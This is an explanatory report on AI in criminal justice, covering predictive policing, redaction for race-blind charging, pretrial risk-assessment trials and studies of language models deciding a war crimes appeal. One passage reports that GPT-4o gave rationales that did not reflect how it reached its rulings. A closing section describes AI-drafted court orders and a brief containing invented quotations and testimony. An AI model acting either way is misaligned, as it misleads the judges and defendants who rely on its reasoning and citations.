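Place-based prediction estimates where crime is likely to happen, usually from the type, place and time of past crimes reported to the police. It produces a map or list of small areas for officers to patrol. PredPol, a program that Los Angeles police used until 2020, marked boxes 500 feet on each side.

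One common method comes from earthquake forecasting. It assumes that a burglary makes others nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake causes aftershocks. In a simple version, the expected number of burglaries in a box per day is

μ + Σ *k*e^(−*ωt*)

where μ is the box's usual rate, *t* is the number of days since each past burglary, *k* is the size of the boost that each burglary gives, and *ω* is how quickly the boost fades. Suppose the usual rate is 0.02 a day, *k* is 0.05 and *ω* is 0.1. A burglary a week ago adds about 0.025, so the expected number is now about 0.045. The risk has more than doubled, but on most days there will still be no burglary in the box.

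Officers typically drive through the marked boxes between emergency calls, hoping their presence will deter crime. The forecast contains no information about any particular person there, so it can't provide the reasonable suspicion they need to stop someone. An officer who expects a burglary may still mistake an ordinary man with a rucksack for a burglar.

Trials of these patrols have had conflicting results. Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that patrols in Los Angeles that followed a program's forecasts reduced crime by about 7 per cent, but several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. RAND researchers evaluated an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant reduction in property crime. The news organisation The Markup later checked more than 23,000 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime.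 However, a low hit rate is normal for rare events, and patrols that prevented the predicted crimes would lower it further. A more useful test would compare the software with a map of last year's burglaries, which costs almost nothing.

Person-based prediction estimates who will be involved in crime. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used arrest records, including those of people's associates, to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied an early version for RAND. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the list, and some seem to have used it to find suspects. A person's score might have justified offering them help, but it drew police attention to them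 instead. Chicago has since dropped the list.

Warren and colleagues conclude from the use of predictive policing in Los Angeles and Chicago that it can reinforce biased enforcement, partly because the resulting arrests are added to the data used for later predictions.

### Evidence review and diversion

Even a routine case can now include hours of body-camera footage and thousands of phone messages. AI can transcribe the recordings, group similar messages and find every mention of a name. The prosecutor should open the original recording before relying on a summary of it. AI searches could also help defendants, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and AI could find evidence they would otherwise miss.

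The check is weakest when a search finds nothing. A prosecutor can open a clip that the software flagged, but she has no reason to open the ones it passed over. Offices can have someone review a random sample of the rejected files. If a reviewer reads 200 rejected messages and finds nothing important, the share of rejected messages that are important is probably below 1.5 per cent. That could still leave up to 150 important messages in a set of 10,000, so a serious case may need a larger sample.

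AI could also recommend people for diversion, which lets an accused person avoid prosecution or a conviction by completing treatment, community service or some other programme. The prosecutor needs to know how much diversion would change each person's risk of reoffending. Suppose one man has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending if prosecuted and 25 per cent if diverted, while another has a 10 per cent chance either way. A tool that recommended diversion for the people at lowest risk would select the second man, even though diverting the first would prevent more crime.

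This effect can be large. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2023) studied borderline nonviolent misdemeanour cases in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, where chance partly determined whether a defendant got a lenient prosecutor. Not prosecuting these defendants roughly halved their chance of facing a new criminal complaint within two years. A tool that only predicts reoffending would not estimate how the decision to prosecute changes that chance.

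The case against software that recommends charges rests on accountability as well as the moral judgement involved. In *Progressive Algorithms*, Ravid and Haim (2022) argue that voters can remove an elected prosecutor whose charging decisions they dislike, but that algorithms tend to move responsibility to the private companies that design them.

### Race-blind charging

AI can also help prosecutors by hiding information from them. In race-blind charging, software removes signs of race from a police report before a prosecutor makes a first decision about the case.

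In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) tested software for hiding race from prosecutors at a large district attorney's office. The software replaced mentions of race, some physical descriptions, people's names and locations with labels. It also replaced officers' names, because a prosecutor might know which neighbourhood an officer works in. A prosecutor might read, for example, that Suspect 1, in a black jacket, pushed Victim 1 outside a shop. The software kept the jacket's colour because it was relevant and did not indicate race.

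The prosecutor read the edited report and recorded whether she would probably charge the case. A day or two later, she read the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If she changed her mind, she had to write down why.

The pilot found no clear effect on charging. Prosecutors charged 57 per cent of the cases that had a blind review and 52 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with a blind review as without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4), a range that includes fairly large effects in either direction. The office also may have had little bias to remove, since the researchers found no significant racial difference in its earlier charging decisions once they adjusted for the facts of each case.

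After reading the full file, prosecutors reversed their initial view in 144 of the 416 cases with a blind review, or about a third. They had good reason to read it, because a video might show that the suspect acted in self-defence. But the file also revealed the suspect's race, so the written explanation was the only remaining safeguard against bias.

California adopted a similar procedure for the whole state. A 2022 law has required prosecutors since January 2025 to make a first decision from a redacted report, and Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) sets out the steps:

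1. The office removes direct signs of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from at least the narrative part of the police report, by hand or with software.
2. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts decides only whether to charge the case.
3. The office reviews the full file and chooses the individual charges.
4. If the two reviews disagree, the office records the change and the reason for it.

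The law exempts some crimes, including homicide, domestic violence and sex crimes, according to GovTech. Law360 (2025) reported that some offices missed the January deadline and blamed funding and technical problems. In August 2026 the Commission ruled that local governments could recover most of the new costs from the state.

In the second step, California prosecutors choose charges after they have seen the full file, so the blind review won't prevent bias from affecting whether Mercer is charged with burglary or trespass. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of federal cases by Starr and Rehavi, which traced most of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to prosecutors' initial choice of charges, especially charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

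In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested whether the redaction works in bc2, a program they developed themselves. Of California's 58 counties, 29 reported using bc2, and prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In 3.3 per cent of narratives from police reports across the country, the latest version missed something that the law requires it to remove. A single missed name in a long report counted as a failure. The researchers also used the test to improve the program, for example by fixing an early version that overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male.

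They then measured how well a model could still predict a suspect's race. The table gives the AUC for telling non-white suspects from white ones in the same county (0.5 is no better than chance).

| What the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's additional redactions | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged crime | 0.529 |

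California's rules leave a lot of information about race in the report, mainly because they don't cover addresses and neighbourhoods. By removing these and more physical descriptions, bc2 eliminates about 43 per cent of the remaining information about race beyond what the basic facts reveal. This estimate is based on AI models' guesses about race, and an experienced local prosecutor might guess better or worse.

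None of this shows whether race-blind charging makes decisions fairer. Prosecutors who can't see a suspect's race may assume that everyone belongs to the group they see most often, and treat everyone more harshly. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently finished a randomised trial of the effect on charging, but they didn't report the results. The trial should provide much better evidence than the pilot. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded it, said the trial would include up to a dozen offices in three states.

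### How much to rely on AI before a case reaches court

The best argument for AI at these stages is that people don't have time to read everything. A prosecutor with a few minutes for each file will miss things that software could find in seconds, including evidence that a suspect is innocent. A phone record put Trevis Williams 12 miles from the crime, and finding it earlier could have kept him out of jail.

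The argument for limits on AI is that the state starts using force at this stage, while the defence can do little to check the evidence. Someone can lose a job over an arrest even if prosecutors drop the case a week later. Defence lawyers may never learn how AI was involved. Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) says that one New York police unit found no match for the suspect in Williams's case, but another produced one a few hours later. The lawyers still didn't know how the second unit had found the match or which photographs it had searched.

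These arguments support different rules for evidence that clears a suspect and evidence that incriminates him. If AI finds a recording that seems to clear Mercer, a detective can listen to it, and a mistake usually wastes some of her time. But a mistaken face match could put him in jail. Police should therefore be free to use AI widely to look for reasons to drop a suspect, but should need independent evidence before they act against one.

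| Use | Role the evidence supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | AI supplies information | Police find evidence unrelated to the suspect's face before a lineup or an arrest |
| Police reports | AI recommends a draft, starting with minor incidents | The department keeps the first draft and checks samples against the video |
| Place-based prediction | AI supplies information about where to patrol | The forecasts beat a simple map of past crimes, and officers never use them as grounds for a stop |
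| Person-based prediction | No AI in choosing suspects | Any trial offers services only and keeps the list away from investigators |
| Evidence review | AI supplies information | Staff open the originals and sample what the software rejected |
| Diversion | AI recommends, in trials only | The tool estimates the benefit of diversion, and no one is refused because of a score alone |
| Choice of charges | No AI recommendation for now | A prosecutor chooses and gives her own reasons |
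| Race-blind charging | AI edits the file, and a prosecutor makes both decisions | The office tests the redactions and publishes how often decisions change |

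## Release or detention before trial

At a release hearing, the judge can release the accused person on a promise to return, add conditions such as monitoring, or require a deposit with the court, called cash bail. In some cases, the judge can order jail with no option to pay. The accused has not been convicted, so the usual view is that he should go home unless the risk is high. Detention also affects whether he pleads guilty, which a later section covers.

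Researchers have measured this stage better than any other, so they can compare a judge alone, a tool alone, and a judge who sees the tool's recommendation. The results conflict. In New York, a simulated algorithm did much better than the judges, but in Wisconsin, a simple tool would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge it advised.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Both court trials in this section tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development and helped pay for the trials. The formula predicts three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Its nine factors are the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed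 court dates and incarceration. It does not use race or gender. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights appear to come from logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research published the points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Suppose Mercer has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour, and missed his only court date last year. A dash means the factor doesn't count towards that outcome.

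| Factor | Mercer | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past convictions, misdemeanour or felony | One misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Older missed court dates | None | 0 | – | – |
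| Past sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Score** | | 4 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 | No violence flag |

Each court system writes a matrix that turns these scores into a recommendation for the judge. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) issued one for courts in Arizona that adds the two six-point scores. A total of 5 or less means release on a promise to return, 6 to 8 means release with increasingly strict conditions, and 9 or more means the strictest conditions if the judge releases the person at all. Mercer's total is 6, so the recommendation is release with the lightest set of conditions. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must report the three scores separately and must not combine them. Mercer's judge learns more from separate scores, which show that the concern is about missing court and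 not about crime.

Small facts can change the recommendation. If Mercer had not missed a court date while he was in hospital, he would score 2 on both scales, and the Arizona matrix would recommend release with no conditions. If he were 22 instead of 24, he would get two more points toward his new-arrest score, and the matrix would recommend stricter conditions.

The matrix is where a court system sets its cut-offs, so two counties could use identical scores and get very different recommendations.

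### The missing outcomes

It is hard to say whether judges or tools decide better, because no one can observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with similar records. She releases 60, of whom four miss court, and jails the other 40. If she chose the 40 at random, about three of them would have missed court, the same rate as among the 60. If she jailed them because each had told her he was leaving the state, nearly all 40 might have. The data would look the same in both cases. A tool trained on these data has the same problem, because it learns only from the people whom judges released.

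Many courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release far more of them than others. Comparing these judges helps estimate how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 4 miss court. A lenient judge in the same courthouse releases 95 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 miss court. Even if all five defendants the lenient judge jailed would have missed court too, the total would be 15. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so at most about 15 of them would have missed court if all had been released. Four did, which leaves at most about 11 of the 40 she jailed, or 28 per cent.

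Researchers can also use the lenient judge's cases to test an algorithm fairly. They can have the algorithm pick 35 people it would jail from the 95 she released. That leaves 60 people, as many as the strict judge released, and researchers know from the records whether each of them missed court. If fewer than four did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

This method can only estimate outcomes for the kinds of defendants the most lenient judge releases. If every judge in the courthouse jails people accused of murder, random assignment can't show what those defendants would have done if released.

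### Algorithm against judge in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) started most of the later debate by comparing judges' decisions with a model's. They trained the model, a series of decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, on records of hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated using the model to choose whom to jail. In the simulation, the city could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

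"Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The researchers also found reductions in the other outcomes they checked, including violent crime. The headline figures rest on the assumption that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts, which may overstate the algorithm's advantage. But the algorithm also did better in a comparison based on lenient and strict judges, which needs less guesswork.

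Judges in the study released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. This finding hardly depends on estimating what detained defendants would have done if released. It is hard to think of information available only to the judges that would justify those releases.

Rambachan, also using New York data, asked whether a judge's decisions could come from accurate predictions, allowing for her private information and her own view of which errors are worse. The strict judge in the earlier example jailed 40 people, of whom at most 28 per cent would have missed court. If she also released a group of people with longer records, and half of them missed court, she would have jailed the lower-risk group and released the higher-risk one. A judge who predicted accurately and applied the same cut-off to everyone wouldn't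 do that, whatever she privately knew about them. The earlier estimate that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes is based on tests of this kind.

That figure is a minimum, since the test detects only mistakes too large to have another explanation, so the other judges didn't necessarily predict well. A judge whom the test flags might also not have made a mistake if she had a good reason to tolerate more missed court dates from some people than from others, for example because their alleged crimes were minor. Rambachan allowed for some such differences, but no test can allow for all of them.

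### The judge with and without a tool in Dane County

Researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to see how judges respond to a recommendation, which simulations can't show. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first randomised trial of risk scores in real criminal cases. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout gave the PSA scores, the facts behind them, and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no payment. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the lawyers added facts about the defendant's job, family or time in the area.

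The published analyses cover the trial's first year and include only the first case for each of 1,891 defendants. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
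| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended bail, judge didn't set it | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decisions matched about 70 per cent of the recommendations when the judge had not seen them, and about 76 per cent when the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the printout, which added only about six percentage points. The printout had almost no effect on how often the judge set bail (25 per cent of cases without it and 26 per cent with it).

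To judge whether the decisions got better, the researchers had to compare errors without knowing how people given bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this possible because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge with the printout releases more of those people that way, fewer of them must have received needless bail.

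In the first report's data, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group. In the group without the printout, 211 of them had a new arrest and 494 didn't, compared with 202 and 503 in the group with it. As a share of all cases in each group, missed offenders fell by about 1.1 percentage points and needless bail by about 0.7 points. Total errors for new arrests therefore fell by a little under 2 points, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error at about 7 points either way. Using slightly updated data and a more careful method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in total errors, missed offenders or needless bail. The trial gives courts no reason to expect a big improvement from the PSA, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

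The printout did affect some people. The *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, written for the county by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, found that defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest received signature bonds in 45 per cent of cases with the printout and 58 per cent without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The stricter conditions did not reduce new arrests or missed court dates, perhaps because many people can pay a small bail and go home anyway.

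### The tool alone in Dane County

The formula alone did not decide any defendant's case in the study. But the researchers knew what it recommended in every case, so they could calculate the best and worst results it could have produced, given every way that people on bail might have behaved without the formula.

The recommendations were for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in 25 per cent. Even on favourable assumptions, following the recommendations automatically would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. It would not have significantly changed the number of missed offenders.

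Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad a needless restriction is compared with a missed offender. For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the judge was better only if one needless bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed arrest. Many people would give needless bail orders less weight than that, and for them the result is unclear. The case for the judge is stronger on violent crime. In their 2024 draft, the judge did better even if one missed violent arrest counted almost three times as much as one needless bail order. The formula alone was never clearly better at any weight they tried, from one hundredth to one hundred.

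They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too would have set needless bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 was much weaker than today's models and was given only the PSA's inputs, not the officer's account of the incident, so the test is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

Finally, the researchers looked for the best rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. The rule they found would show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. In most cases, the judge would do just as well without the recommendation. Even this rule would reduce errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

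### Why New York and Dane County point in different directions

The cut-off is probably the biggest reason. Kleinberg and colleagues set their model to jail as many people as the judges did, so it could outperform them only by choosing different people. In Dane County the cut-off came from the local matrix, which was stricter than the judge. A tool that recommends bail far more often than the judge sets it will usually produce more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. Dane County's *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations* (2021) shows that, across about 8,100 cases, the matrix recommended bail above $2,500 in 29 per cent and court commissioners ordered it in 6 per cent. A milder matrix with the same scores might have matched the judge or done better, but nobody has tested one there.

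The tools also differ. The New York model learned from the city's own records and could combine facts in complicated ways. The PSA adds up points for nine factors and uses the same weights in every jurisdiction, so it probably ranks defendants less accurately than the New York model.

The New York results average over many judges, some of them apparently poor at prediction. But a single judge made all the decisions in the Dane County data, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025). That judge may have been unusually good, or may have known many of the defendants from earlier cases.

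The researchers also handled missing outcomes differently. Kleinberg and colleagues filled them in with a plausible guess, so their figures are precise but could be wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave wide ranges that are harder to dispute because they allow for every possible outcome.

These results are compatible because a good model can probably rank defendants better than the average judge in a large city, while a simple formula with a strict matrix can do worse than one judge in Wisconsin. A court choosing a tool can't rely on either result without checking its own matrix and judges.

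### The Utah trial

A second trial tested the PSA in four Utah counties under very different conditions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The researchers randomly assigned whether the judge would see each defendant's PSA, and kept the same assignment if police arrested the defendant again.

Utah judges made the first decision on release without a hearing. On a computer, they read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up, and, in half of the cases, the PSA. No lawyer spoke, and Mercer's sister would have had no chance to offer him a room. Without a hearing, a judge loses much of the advantage that a human has over a formula.

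The judges here were much stricter than the tool's recommendations. The PSA recommended release without bail for about 65 per cent of defendants. Judges who didn't see it released 18 per cent without bail, and judges who did released 24 per cent. Seeing the PSA made judges more lenient, but they still often required bail when it recommended release without it. This happened in 46 per cent of all cases when judges saw the PSA, down from 53 per cent when they didn't.

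Among defendants whose judges didn't see the PSA, the share with a new arrest within two years was as follows.

| | PSA recommended release | PSA didn't recommend release |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without bail | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge set bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

Both the tool and the judges seem to have identified real differences in risk, since the rate of new arrests is higher in the second column and in the second row. But these are raw figures. Some people who received bail avoided a new arrest only because they were in jail, and bail may have made a new arrest more likely for others by causing them to lose a job or a home. The table can't show how many of the 14 per cent would have had a new arrest without bail, or whether bail helped the other 86 per cent.

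### What a triage score would measure

An ordinary risk score has the same limitation here as in diversion. It estimates how likely someone is to get into trouble if the judge releases him without bail, but not whether bail would help. To address this, Imai, Shin and colleagues propose a triage score that sorts people into four types by what they would do under each decision.

| Type | If released without bail | If given bail |
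|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest if released without bail, so they get the same risk score. The first has a 25 per cent chance of being preventable (arrested only if bail is not set) and a 5 per cent chance of being hopeless (arrested either way), so bail would cut his risk to 5 per cent. The second has a 5 per cent chance of being preventable, a 25 per cent chance of being hopeless and a 5 per cent chance of being backlash (arrested only if bail is set). Bail would leave his risk at 30 per cent, so setting it would only harm him.

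A court would then assign a value to each decision for each type of person. It could, for example, add a penalty called regret to the decision to set bail for a safe person, because releasing him would have turned out just as well.

Nobody can see a person's type, because the judge makes only one decision about him. The method avoids this problem by requiring that the two outcomes be valued separately and the values added. It then requires estimates only of each person's risk with bail and without it, not of how the two outcomes are related. When the judge has only two options, the method amounts to comparing two risks instead of looking at one. It adds more when she can choose between release, low bail, high bail and jail.

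Estimating the risk with bail still requires assuming that people who received bail and people who didn't were otherwise alike, once researchers account for everything the judges knew. This would be hard to believe for most courts, but it is more plausible in Utah because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the officers' written accounts.

In their results, decisions made with the PSA look better when the court considers bail a serious harm, which makes sense because the PSA made Utah judges more lenient. Other values leave the comparison unclear or reverse it. The paper demonstrates a method, and the researchers have not built a triage score for any court to use.

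### Judges who change their behaviour during a trial

In both trials, the same judges decided some cases with the PSA and others without it. The usual analysis assumes that seeing the tool in one case doesn't affect how a judge decides the next. Raji and Liu doubt this. A judge who wants to treat people consistently may ignore a printout she gets only half the time. She might also learn which factors the formula uses and apply them to every case. Either habit would make the tool's effect look smaller than it would be in regular use.

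They model the first habit by assuming that a judge is more likely to follow a recommendation she disagrees with when she sees the tool in a larger share of her cases. Suppose this chance is 20 per cent plus 0.4 times that share. If she sees the tool in half of her cases during a trial, she follows 40 per cent of such recommendations. If the court then uses it in every case, she follows 60 per cent. If following all of them would raise the bail rate by 10 percentage points, the trial would measure an increase of 4 points, but full adoption would produce an increase of 6.

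A trial that shows a judge half of the tool's warnings can also exaggerate the effect of showing her all of them. A court can monitor or jail only so many people, so she may respond less to each warning as warnings become more common. She may also stop trusting the tool if she sees it make mistakes, in which case the result depends on how accurate the tool was during the trial.

Raji and Liu tested these ideas by simulating judges with the Dane County data. Giving one judge the tool in every case and another judge none, instead of giving it to both in half their cases, changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These figures depend on the behaviour they assumed, and nobody has shown that the real judge behaved that way. Imai, Jiang and colleagues had tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant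 effect. But their test changed only the order of the cases, and the judge would still have seen the tool in about half of them, so it couldn't have detected the effect of changing that share.

The remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges always have the tool and others never do. This requires many judges, because two judges may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. It was impossible in Dane County, where the study had only one judge.

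### How to divide the decision

A judge should make every decision to jail a defendant or require money bail. The Dane County results are evidence against letting a formula make these decisions alone, and the New York results come from simulations of an approach that no court has tried.

The evidence better supports the earlier idea of releasing low-risk people automatically. In Utah, judges set bail against the PSA's advice for about half of all defendants, although they had only a file to read and held no hearing that might have given them information the formula lacked. A court could make release the default for people with low scores and require judges who disagree to give reasons. No trial has tested such a default, so a court should begin with minor charges and keep comparing the results with those of its old practice.

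A high score is a good reason to spend more time on a case. New York judges released many of the defendants with the highest predicted risk, and the best rule in Dane County would show judges the PSA only for high scores with a violence flag. A court could give these defendants a longer hearing, where a defence lawyer is present and can challenge the recommendation. For defendants with scores in the middle, the judge can decide with or without the PSA, since it made little difference in the trials. A later section discusses whether she should follow its recommendation when she disagrees.

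All of this depends on the matrix, because the same nine factors produced recommendations stricter than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah.

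## Verdict, sentence and parole

Unlike the release decision, a verdict is about a past event, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. A sentence is only partly a forecast, because the judge also considers what the crime deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. Parole is closer to the release hearing, because a court has already set the punishment and the board mostly judges how the prisoner would behave outside. The board also has years of new information about him.

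### Language models in court

Courts use language models mainly for the work around a decision, such as transcribing hearings, finding precedents, summarising filings and drafting orders. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), about 62 per cent of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5 per cent used one daily. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that legal research was the most common use and that a third of the judges let their staff use AI. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of users could be lower. The sample also included bankruptcy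 judges, who don't try criminal cases.

Some uses of AI are easy to check. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina* (2025) describes a judge who used ChatGPT to rewrite a paragraph of a ruling in simple language for someone with little education. Criminal courts there also use AymurAI, which suggests names and addresses to remove from rulings before publication. A member of staff accepts or rejects each suggestion. In both cases the judge has already decided, and a human can compare the AI's output with the original text.

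### A war crimes appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

Researchers have also tested language models on the decision itself. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) wrote a simulated war crimes appeal for 31 American federal judges and later gave it to 91 students. Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, a study first released in January 2025.

The defendant was a senior officer who had supplied an allied army that killed civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding the army's crimes. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn wrote four versions of the case. In two, an earlier ruling supported the conviction by holding that prosecutors didn't need this proof. In the other two, an earlier ruling required it. They also varied the defendant's character, which was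 irrelevant to the legal question. He either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times, using a setting that lets the model's answers vary. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are derived from the differences they report between groups.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
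|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest gap is in the first row, where the law supported conviction and the defendant was likeable. Most judges overturned the conviction, while GPT-4o upheld it every time. Overall, precedent influenced GPT-4o and the students but not the judges, and the defendant's character influenced only the judges.

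Only about eight judges decided each version, and, oddly, they upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when precedent was against it than when precedent supported it. The 100 runs of GPT-4o show only how consistent one model is, so they are not equivalent to 100 judges. The model wasn't especially consistent, since 24 of the 100 decisions changed when Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same settings.

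Each group also wrote short explanations. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, and the judges mentioned it in 61 per cent of theirs. Nobody mentioned sympathy, not even the judges whose decisions it seems to have swayed. GPT-4o never gave reasons that contradicted its own decision, but three judges did, perhaps because they had only an hour.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, sympathy did not affect its decisions. They also told it to decide the first version of the case as a legal realist, someone who thinks rulings depend on moral and practical concerns as well as rules. It still upheld the conviction every time, but now wrote about the realities of war and the need to hold people accountable. If a model can give different reasons for the same result when asked, its written reasons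 are poor evidence of how it reached that result.

Newer models mostly behaved the same way. Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times, using six other models and GPT-4o at different settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full case file instead of the summaries GPT-4o needed, followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character. GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges. Today's models are stronger than all of these, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

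### Whether strict rule-following is a strength

Posner and Saran lean towards calling the models' adherence to rules a fault. They reason that the models decide like students, and since few people would want students as judges, the experienced judges are probably doing something better. On this view, a good judge departs from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result.

That argument assumes that experienced judges are better than students at everything. Students may be much worse at running a trial but better at ignoring a fact that shouldn't count. A second experiment makes the judges' behaviour look less like wisdom. It asked 61 judges to decide which state's law governed the damages after a car accident. Neither the legal rules nor sympathy for the people involved had a measurable influence on their choices, so it's hard to see what purpose their departures from the rules served.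 Most of the language models followed the rules. Some judges also made factual or legal errors and the models made none, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

Applying the law strictly can also protect unpopular defendants. In the last row of the table, precedent favoured a man who had mocked the tribunal, yet the judges upheld his conviction 88 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-4o. With so few judges, that difference could be due to chance. But a judge who bends the law for defendants she likes can also bend it against those she dislikes. A defendant's later good works should not affect the decision on guilt, though they can count in his favour at sentencing.

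Following precedent strictly becomes a fault when the law is wrong or unsettled. The two precedents in the experiment were real but contradictory rulings by the same tribunal, from 2004 and 2014. Neither was binding, so a judge could lawfully reject the one she was given. Courts correct bad precedents because a judge eventually refuses to follow one, and voters and other judges can dispute her decision.

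These experiments also leave out most of what happens at a trial. The models answered a question of law on agreed facts and did not have to decide whether a witness was lying or whether the man on the shop's camera was Mercer.

### Errors in court documents

Courts have issued AI-drafted orders with serious mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says that staff of two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, named people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft his order, in a civil case, and that the court had mistakenly published an early draft before anyone reviewed it. In his chambers, a second clerk now checks every draft, and staff print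 out every case the draft cites. Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting orders with AI.

Lawyers can bring similar errors into court. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer whose brief appealing a murder conviction contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). The lawyer had not checked the brief, and his client had the most to lose from its errors.

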